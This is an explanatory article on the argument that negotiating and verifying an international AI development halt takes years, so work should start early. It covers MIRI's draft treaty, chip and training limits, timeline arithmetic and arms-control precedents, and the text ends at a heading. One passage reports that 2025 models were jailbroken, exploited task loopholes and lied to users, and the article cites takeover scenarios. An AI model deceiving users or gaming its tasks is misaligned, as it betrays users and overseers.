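# Treaty and verification lead times as an argument for halting AI development early

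## The argument and the agreement it is about

The lead-time argument is a case, made in debates over AI governance, for starting work on an international halt to advanced AI long before anyone can show that the danger has arrived. A halt, in this debate, means an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), usually with existing systems still allowed. Its advocates want to prevent superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at all, or virtually all, cognitive tasks, because they expect that whoever built it with today's methods would lose control of it, with human extinction as a likely result. The argument turns on lead time: the time from the start of serious work on an agreement to the day when it restrains its parties and they can check one another. It has four premises and a conclusion:

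1. A halt must be international, because a country that stops alone leaves its rivals free to carry on.
2. Rival states will not stop on trust, so an international halt needs an agreement that its parties can check.
3. Agreements of that kind take years to make and put to work.
4. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and clear warning may come late or never.
5. Therefore work on the agreement must begin well before the danger is visible.

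Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use rough estimates to support the claim that no country can usefully stop alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that these are loose guesses and that catching up with the frontier isn't the same as reaching superintelligence. But even if the gaps were twice as long, a halt by one or two countries would still be temporary. An agreement would also need checks, because each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips and wouldn't trust its voluntary declarations.

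The claim about years is the one that can be tested against history. A frightened government could perhaps order its own companies to stop within days, but the order wouldn't bind anyone abroad. The slow part is getting everyone else to join and then making sure they have.

The argument for beginning now depends on uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive. If everyone knew that it was forty years away and that an agreement would take ten, governments could wait thirty years and still be in time. The need to begin now follows only if superintelligence might arrive much sooner than the best guess, and if nobody can count on noticing that it is close.

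The list also assumes that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify stopping AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far beyond what regulators accept in other fields, such as nuclear power. A reader who thinks the risk is close to zero will see no need for the treaty, however long it takes to write.

### Why halt advocates need it

The more familiar argument for a halt is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, so superintelligence will probably arrive before alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues make this argument and cite the failures of the models of their day. Users could still talk the models into forbidden outputs, and the models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to the people using them.

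That record is alarming if superintelligence is five years off, but much less so if it is forty years off. A research field can change almost completely in forty years, and the misbehaviour of models in 2025 is poor evidence of what researchers will know in 2065. An essay in TIME noted the political side of this weakness, which is that many people find a global pause unpalatable because the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to arrive.

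The lead-time argument is also meant to hold on long timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, best given as a spread of probabilities. Someone who puts the likely date in the 2050s can accept that it might come sooner, that alignment might not be finished by then, and that treaties are slow. They needn't believe alignment researchers are bound to fail. If the researchers succeed, the world will have put some diplomatic and engineering work into an agreement it never used.

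The argument still requires some pessimism about alignment. If researchers were certain to solve alignment with decades to spare, nobody would need the treaty, so the time it takes to negotiate would be no reason to start early.

### Who makes it, and on what grounds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, makes the plainest version of the argument. The *Summary* (2026) of its strategy paper on AI governance recommends building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development. MIRI reasons that a halt may turn out to be necessary and that the machinery "could take years" to build, so there is a strong case for starting. It adds that governments could build the machinery without first agreeing that a halt is needed, since hardly anyone would object to being *able* to stop a potentially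 catastrophic technology. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made much the same argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that the political will for a halt is missing, but that governments should build the capability so that they have the option.

Lead times are only part of MIRI's case. The same summary describes smarter-than-human AI as imminent and a global halt as the only sufficient response. MIRI would start with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

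Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead emphasize uncertainty about timing. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* compares the situation with 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about atomic weapons but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. They see "a strong chance that nobody will ever know" the date of superintelligence until it is too late for the international community to act. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI likewise tells policymakers to act before they know how much time is left. MIRI would not be surprised if such AI arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

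That is an argument from uncertainty, supported by a fairly short timeline, and the slowness of treaties plays little part in it. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares do note that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed nine years of intermittent talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. But they mention this to show that several separate treaties might share the work, not to argue for an early start.

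Campaign groups, including PauseAI and Andrea Miotti's ControlAI, have urged politicians to seek an international agreement. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* makes the lead-time argument that getting from protests and lobbying to a treaty in effect "could take many years", but lists it third. PauseAI's main argument is that the chance of catastrophe *soon* is already high enough to justify a pause. It supports this with a rule it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that anyone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if the shortest possible one applied. Under that rule, if the shortest possible deadline were close enough, there would be a case for acting now even if treaties took only a few months.

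An argument for halting AI development can leave out lead times without assuming short timelines. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given in August 2025, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the sensible thing is to brake because nobody can see the edge. The analogy requires no estimate of the distance to the edge, but it also leaves out how long the car takes to stop. The lead-time argument adds that if stopping takes several years, the driver has to brake several years before the edge, wherever it is.

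Some advocates direct this point at people with longer timelines. They say that anyone who expects fully general AI in about a decade should already think it late to be opening talks. They answer the objection that nobody yet knows what the rules should be by saying that negotiators usually begin with a shared goal and work out the details as they go. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, partly supports them. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their annotated draft that the treaty's text left the specifics of inspection to later arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Deferring the details in this way helps talks open, but on this model the details still take time to settle later.

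### What the parties would have to agree and build

How long an agreement takes depends on what is in it, and the most detailed example is the one that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI and published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it again, under the same title, in a set of conference proceedings the following July. They don't expect governments to adopt it soon, and say that the political will does not exist. They want a text ready for the day when it does. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft goes through its fifteen articles, which come down to five kinds of commitment, each with something that somebody has to build:

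| | What the parties agree | What somebody has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The United States and China lead, through an Executive Council that decides by consensus; other states join | A technical body with inspectors, analysts and a director-general |
| Training | No training runs above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² | Reporting channels, and secure on-site review of code and data |
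| Chips | Owners move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities | A record of existing chips, tracking of new ones from the factory, and ways to tell what chips are doing |
| Research | No work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or weakens the checks | A list of restricted topics, an enforcement agency in each state, and protected channels for whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and, in the last resort, narrow cyber or military action against a superintelligence project | Shared intelligence, short-notice inspections and a procedure for disputes |

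The training limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs during training. They are low enough that a developer could not lawfully retrain DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models of 2025, from scratch. Scher and colleagues estimate that these took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but further training of a finished model would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations. The draft also allows narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

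The rules on chips exist to make the training limits enforceable. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes from specialised chips. These are easier to control than software, which can be copied anywhere, because they are expensive and few factories can make them. The draft therefore lets people keep clusters outside monitored facilities only up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That limit is low enough to make a banned training run slow. A cluster that size performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed it would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. It would need about a week to reach 10²², where the duty to seek approval begins. Several hidden clusters working together would be quicker, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training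 spread across many sites.

None of these figures is settled. In Scher's talk three months before publication, the limit on unmonitored clusters was still eight H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the numbers in their own version as best guesses.

The limits on research are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues say they would normally oppose them. They include them because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold a year, so a fixed cap on compute would permit more capable models every year. They think the restrictions are feasible because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. In his talk, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

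The proposals differ in how many governments must agree at the outset, which matters a good deal for lead time. Scher and colleagues start with two and expect them to draw in or pressure the rest. The version on the book's website has a fifteen-seat council, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that every UN member state signs. Two governments can presumably settle a text faster than 193. But Scher and colleagues say a halt has to cover all countries to work, so starting with two only postpones part of the diplomacy.

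The halt itself could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only when, among other things, alignment researchers have a years-long record of success. A state that wanted to leave earlier would have to give twelve months' notice.

### From proposal to working checks

A treaty goes through several stages before it restrains anybody, and people who say that treaties take years don't always mean the same stages. It starts as a proposal. MIRI's draft comes from private researchers, and no government has yet proposed it to another. Governments then negotiate the text and sign it to endorse the result, though for most major treaties a signature does not yet bind the state. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty it has signed, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The treaty becomes legally binding on its parties when it enters into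 force, often once a set number of states have ratified it.

A halt also requires working verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps to an agreement. A treaty can be in force before its inspectors have instruments or a complete list of sites. By the premises of the lead-time argument, such a treaty would not yet be effective, because the parties would still be relying on trust.

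The stages can overlap. Engineers can work on ways of monitoring chips before diplomatic talks begin, and MIRI's path to adoption depends on this. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, each would start tracking its own chips, and early research on verification would begin. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps, testing the checks together as they negotiated. MIRI does not say how long any of the steps would take.

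### Three things that "start now" can mean

"We must start now" can be a call to campaign. Persuading voters and officials requires nothing of governments, and it is the easiest conclusion to draw from the premises, since no state opens negotiations on a treaty that nobody has asked for. It can also be a call to prepare by building the diplomatic, legal and technical means for a halt without yet stopping development. Governments would then have to do more, including appointing negotiators, paying for verification research and making companies account for their chips. MIRI's proposed off switch is an example.

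The argument can also mean that development should stop now. PauseAI wants this, but the premises fit it awkwardly. If a halt must be international and takes years to arrange, it can't happen this year. The remaining options are a halt that takes effect as soon as the agreement is ready, without waiting for a warning, and national halts in the meantime. PauseAI asks for both. Its proposal calls on individual countries, especially the United States, to pause immediately, although PauseAI also warns that a national pause could let a less cooperative country develop advanced AI first.

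People at MIRI emphasize different approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that governments might prefer smaller steps that only keep the option of a halt open, but they advise against this because they think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". In the same footnote, they refer readers who still prefer the smaller steps to their colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, who are working them out.

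## Counting back from an uncertain arrival date

If superintelligence arrives at time T and an agreement has a lead time of L years, work on the agreement must begin by T − L. Nobody knows T, so nobody can calculate that deadline. The useful quantity is the probability that superintelligence arrives before the agreement works. Starting later raises that probability by an amount that depends on how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive.

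### A worked example

Suppose that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it hasn't arrived already. A forecast then comes down to one number, the median m, which is the number of years within which superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive. A median of thirty years means a chance of about 2.3% a year, and a median of two years means about 29%. The chance that superintelligence *still hasn't* arrived halves every m years, as in radioactive decay, so after t years it is 2^(−t/m). If governments wait d years before they start, the agreement works after L + d years, and so:

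chance of being too late = 1 − 2^(−(L + d)/m)

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead time L is six years. With a median arrival time of ten years and a prompt start, the chance of arrival before the agreement is in place is 1 − 2^(−0.6), or 34.0%. Waiting three years to start raises it to 1 − 2^(−0.9), or 46.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other medians, and for a much quicker agreement with a lead time of one year.

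| Median arrival | L = 6, start now | L = 6, start in 3 years | Cost of waiting | L = 1, start now | L = 1, start in 3 years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 12.9% | 18.8% | 5.8 points | 2.3% | 8.8% | 6.5 points |
| 10 years | 34.0% | 46.4% | 12.4 points | 6.7% | 24.2% | 17.5 points |
| 5 years | 56.5% | 71.3% | 14.8 points | 12.9% | 42.6% | 29.6 points |
| 2 years | 87.5% | 95.6% | 8.1 points | 29.3% | 75.0% | 45.7 points |

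For the six-year agreement, waiting does the most damage when the median is about five years. A three-year delay matters only if superintelligence arrives between year six, when a prompt agreement would take effect, and year nine, when a delayed one would. If superintelligence arrives in year four, both agreements are too late, and if it arrives in year twenty, both are in time. A median of five years puts more probability between years six and nine than a much shorter or longer median does.

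With a thirty-year median, delay adds fairly little risk, but 5.8 points is still a lot if one thinks being late would mean extinction.

The bottom row, with its two-year median, is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty and expects superintelligence very soon. Starting a six-year agreement promptly instead of three years late lowers the chance of being too late by only 8.1 points, to 87.5%. Cutting the lead time from six years to one lowers it by another 58 points, to 29.3%. On very short timelines, the argument therefore supports faster instruments, such as agreements between governments that don't need ratification, over slow treaties. It still supports starting promptly, because waiting three years to begin a one-year instrument raises the chance of being too late by 45.7 points, the largest figure in the table.

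### Two people with the same median

Urgency depends on the early tail, the probability that superintelligence arrives well before the median date. Two forecasters can agree on a median of thirty years and still disagree about the early tail. Suppose one believes in the constant 2.3% a year, which gives the odds in the top row. The other is sure that today's methods lack something that researchers will need at least fifteen years to find, and spreads all the probability over the years after that. For the second forecaster, an agreement that takes six years can't come too late, even after a three-year delay.

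Some advocates of a pause have turned this into a rule by setting the deadline at the date by which superintelligence has a 10% chance of having arrived. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, that date is about 15% of the way to the median date, so it is about a year and a half from now if the median is ten years away and about four and a half years from now if it is thirty. An agreement that takes six years to put in place, started today, would meet the deadline only if the median were about forty years away or more. Whether the figure should be 10% rather than 5% or 20% depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much the preparation costs.

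Still, the 10% rule is better than PauseAI's rule of planning for the shortest possible deadline. If that deadline is a few months, no treaty can meet it, and somebody who planned only for that case would have no reason to negotiate one. A slow agreement is worth pursuing because superintelligence may be far enough away for it to be ready in time, and worth starting promptly because there may be little time to spare.

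### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasters date different events, so their numbers can't go straight into the formula. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events a timeline might run to, including the first system with a particular capability, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the relevant one for a treaty. It may come before superintelligence, in which case governments should count back from a T earlier than the arrival dates forecasters give.

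The most alarming prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would count as superintelligence, would arrive before 2028.

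If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027 implies a median wait of nine to 22 months. An agreement that takes six years would have at least a 90% chance of being too late, and even one that takes a year would have a 31–60% chance. Given those odds, it makes sense that Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it.

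Their main evidence comes from METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. After a study inside the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly can't judge how convincing it is. The magazine also found that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most thought the extreme risks were a few years away, not a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

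Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is nearly as worried as the AI Futures Project. In his Hinton Lectures, he expected much faster gains in capability within a year or two (Christiano, 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). According to a Japanese report, he has also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace (HeadTopics, *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」*, 2026). If that chance stayed the same each year, the median time to superintelligence would be 1.7 years, and an agreement that took six years to reach would be too late in 91% of cases.

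Forecasts like these can change faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty. By January 2026, the AI Futures Project had lengthened its timelines and put superintelligence at 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by spring the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one it inferred from METR's estimate in November. If 2034 is the median, an agreement begun in January that takes six years to complete had about a 40% chance of being too late. By November that chance was 90% or more, although the time needed for a treaty had not changed.

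Forecasts can differ widely even within one team. In spring 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel listed its forecasters' median dates for advanced AI as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The earliest date by which any of them gave it a 10% chance of arriving was October 2027, and the latest date for a 90% chance was "never". Three of the five medians fell too early for an agreement begun that spring if it needed six years to work. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

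The heads of Google DeepMind's research have given similar dates, but for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI, meaning AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg's first milestone is weaker still. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, with even odds of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 Digg, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reported that he had become more confident. But Legg expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, to take another three to six years after minimal AGI, and he places superintelligence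 later still.

Estimating when superintelligence will arrive from a date for AGI requires guessing the gap between them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than a year, a 50% chance that it lasts less than four years and a 75% chance that it lasts less than ten. It measures the gap from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, so the starting point doesn't exactly match Hassabis's definition of AGI. Adding the median gap of four years to Hassabis's date puts superintelligence in about 2032 or 2033. A six-year agreement begun in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2032, so the odds of it being ready in time are roughly even. This is close to the range in which delay does the most harm.

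### The case for a much later date

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts and written reasons from a panel of AI experts. The great majority of the forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who have warned of imminent superintelligence. The paper also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert whose median date is late may therefore still assign a substantial probability to an early arrival.

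Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, gives one argument for a later date. HotNews.ro quotes him as saying that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to come true, and that enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete social change. The point about skills bears directly on T, because AI systems that are very good at mathematics but poor at running a long, messy project may need many more years of work before they can do everything people do. The point about inertia is a weaker reason to expect a later T, since a laboratory could build superintelligence while most offices were still getting used to an earlier model. Astral Codex Ten expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

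Recent experience also counts against the slower forecasts, though only up to a point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The median expert in the panel that Murphy and colleagues ran gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. But someone can underestimate progress in mathematics and on benchmarks and still be right that the last steps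 to superintelligence will take a long time.

For someone who sticks with 2050, the median wait is about 24 years. Under the constant-chance formula, an agreement that takes six years to put in place, begun at the end of 2026, would have a 16% chance of being too late, and a three-year delay would raise that to 23%. Whether those odds are right depends on how likely this person thinks an early arrival is. They are probably reasonable for someone who expects 2050 because the evidence is confusing, but too high for someone who expects it because of a specific obstacle that nobody can clear before 2040.

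### Where the formula is too simple

The chance of superintelligence arriving in a given year probably isn't constant. AI companies have been increasing compute and research staff very quickly, and they can't keep that up forever. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts have a long right tail partly because growth in both slows later on. If superintelligence doesn't arrive during this period of rapid growth, it may take much longer. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's range ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th.

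The effect of delay depends on how the uncertainty is spread, as well as on the median. Suppose someone is undecided between a median arrival time of two years and one of thirty, and gives each an even chance. Their overall median is about six years. If an agreement takes six years to put in place, starting three years later adds 7.0 percentage points to the chance of being too late for this person, compared with 14.6 for someone with the same median who assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival. The increase is smaller for the undecided person because the agreement would probably be too late even without the delay if the short timeline is right, and there is probably time for it if the long one is right. Delay matters more to the undecided person when an agreement takes only one year, since starting three years later raises the chance of being too late from 16% to 42%.

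The talks may also collapse, or a major power may refuse to join. If an attempt has only a one-in-five chance of ever producing a working agreement, the benefit of starting early shrinks to a fifth. With a ten-year median, the three-year delay then lowers the chance of having a working agreement in time by 2.5 percentage points instead of 12.4, and even a prompt start leaves an 87% overall chance of having none in time. Advocates who quote the 12.4-point figure are assuming that the diplomacy succeeds.

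T and L may also be correlated. A frightening accident, or clear evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, could persuade governments to agree much more quickly. The same event would probably also mean that superintelligence was closer than people had thought. With no delay in starting, the formula depends only on the ratio of L to m, so if the median falls, the chance of being too late rises unless the lead time falls by at least the same factor. Suppose such an event cuts the median from ten years to two. If it also cuts the lead time from six years to one, the chance of being too late falls slightly, from 34.0% to 29.3%. If governments only manage to halve the lead time to three years, the chance rises to 65%. Anyone who waits for such an event before starting is therefore relying on governments to move several times faster than usual once it happens.

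People can also change T on purpose. Mowshowitz points out that timelines lengthen if AI companies or governments agree to slow development, and Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody does so to any great extent. If slowing down doubled the median from two years to four, the chance that an agreement that takes six years would come too late would fall from 87.5% to 65%. That reduction is nearly three times as large as the one from starting work on the agreement promptly instead of three years late.

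Finally, L is also a guess. If an agreement is equally likely to take two years or ten, its average lead time is still six years, but with a median arrival date two years away, its chance of being in time is 27% instead of 12.5%. Nearly all of that 27% comes from the possibility that it takes two years. For anyone with short timelines, then, the speed of the fastest past negotiations matters more than the average length.

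## How long arms control treaties took to negotiate

The six-year lead time in those examples was an assumption. Negotiation is a large part of any real lead time, and past treaties give some idea of how long it takes. The table covers nine arms control agreements and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Agreement | What it limits | First formal talks | Signature | Entry into force | Years from talks to signature |
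|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4.8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | Mar 1962 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 6.3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | Aug 1968 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 3.7 |
| SALT I | US and Soviet long-range missiles and missile defences | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 2.5 |
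| INF Treaty | US and Soviet medium-range missiles | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 6.0 |
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 9.1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 12.8 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear tests | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | Apr 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 1.0 |
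| Montreal Protocol (comparison) | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 0.8 |

For the nine arms control agreements, the median time from first talks to signature is 4.8 years. The shortest negotiation took just under a year and the longest almost thirteen. The median time from first talks to entry into force is 6.6 years, counting the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, as the slowest. Six years was therefore a reasonable but slightly optimistic guess for getting a treaty into force.

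The range of negotiation times matters more than the median. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and the same chance of arriving in each year, the chance that it arrives during negotiations is 6% if they are as quick as New START's, 28% if they take the median time, and 59% if they are as slow as those on chemical weapons.

Signature and entry into force are easy to date from treaty texts and archives, but the start of talks is a matter of judgement. The table dates the test ban talks from a conference that opened in Geneva in October 1958. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts more than eight years, starting in May 1955, when a UN subcommittee took up the subject. The start of the non-proliferation talks is even less clear. Ireland first raised non-proliferation at the UN as a separate subject in 1958, the Geneva committee that worked out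 the treaty opened in March 1962, and the United States didn't submit a draft until August 1965. For chemical weapons, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 12 years of negotiation, while Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2022), counts about 20 because it includes looser discussions that began in 1972. Changing just one start date can move the median, which falls to 3.7 years if the non-proliferation talks are dated from the American draft and rises to 6.0 if the test ban talks are dated from 1955.

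### Bargaining and waiting

Negotiations include both bargaining time and waiting time. During bargaining time, diplomats work out the terms of a deal that their governments want. During waiting time, the talks have broken off, or delegates keep meeting although at least one government isn't ready to agree. More staff and better preparation can shorten bargaining time but do much less to shorten waiting time.

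The Limited Test Ban Treaty took about five years to negotiate, but the final talks took ten days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began seeking a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans and British wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, which removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Talks on the narrower treaty opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the delegates initialled the text on 25 July, according to EBSCO.

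But the narrower treaty wasn't a new idea. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis came two months later, and Kimball and Boese (2003) stress how soon the treaty followed it. The eleven days in Moscow show how quickly three governments can write a five-article treaty that they already want, after years of learning exactly where they disagree.

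Negotiators finished the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly by leaving out underground tests, but the superpowers then went on testing underground until the early 1990s, and the comprehensive ban the negotiators had dropped was not signed until 1996. Negotiators of an AI halt could similarly save time by leaving out whatever is hardest to check, most obviously limits on research. But with research unrestricted, better algorithms would keep raising capability even under a cap on compute, so AI development would slow but not stop.

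### Two missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. Department of Defense records that the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, that no talks took place in 1984, and that formal talks resumed in March 1985. Those sixteen months were waiting time, and most of the two years before the walkout probably were too, because the United States preferred to eliminate this class of missile entirely, the Soviet Union opposed any new American missiles in Europe, and neither conceded enough to reach a deal.

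Leadership was part of what changed in 1985. Brookings (2016) points to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that year and doubted that the Soviet economy could sustain its military spending, and to Ronald Reagan's greater interest in arms reductions in his second term. At their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspections in principle. In February 1987 it agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from other nuclear arms. The Americans presented a draft treaty within a week, and the two leaders signed the treaty nine months later. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) describes two obstacles that remained when talks resumed, the Soviet missiles aimed at Asia and the old American-made Pershing I missiles in West Germany. Gorbachev removed the first in July 1987 by agreeing to a worldwide ban. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed the second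 in August by promising to scrap West Germany's 72 Pershings if the superpowers gave up their own missiles.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, emphasise inspections more. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded access to almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor at the gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Arguments about inspection still delayed the treaty at the end, after the negotiators had agreed on the limits.

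The two explanations are compatible. Coe and Vaynman, citing memoirs and Politburo accounts, report that Soviet leaders came to think their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An improved inspection plan might not have persuaded leaders who still accepted the generals' objections.

START I was the first treaty to make deep cuts in US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and its negotiations stopped and restarted along with the INF talks. Formal talks opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982, according to the Reagan Library (1982), and lapsed in late 1983. Yuri Nazarkin, a Soviet ambassador, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) a period when all arms talks had stopped, and credits the four summits of 1985 to 1988 with reversing the decline. When the talks resumed, the two governments had agreed to consider long-range weapons, medium-range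 missiles and missile defence together, so a dispute over one could delay the others. The INF Treaty was separated from the other subjects and signed in 1987, but START I took more than three and a half years longer.

Much of that time went to bargaining. NTI's *START I* lists an overall ceiling of 6,000 warheads for each side, separate ceilings for different kinds of missile, and rules for counting weapons that nobody could easily see. For example, up to a certain number of aircraft, each Soviet bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as eight warheads and each American one as ten, whatever it carried. Every such rule favoured one side, so the two sides had to negotiate it.

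New START took less than a year to negotiate, but its negotiators had START I to work from, and the two countries had been inspecting each other's forces under it for about 15 years. A first treaty on AI would have no such precedent. The table also leaves out the consultations that came before formal negotiations. NTI records that American and Russian officials began consulting on a replacement for START I in March 2007, and that Russia's foreign minister complained in September 2008 that the talks were "not so far heading anywhere". Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, both fairly new in office, agreed in April 2009 to negotiate a new treaty. START I was due to expire that December, and even with that deadline, willing leaders on both sides and an earlier treaty to build on, they signed New START four months after it expired.

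### Chemical weapons

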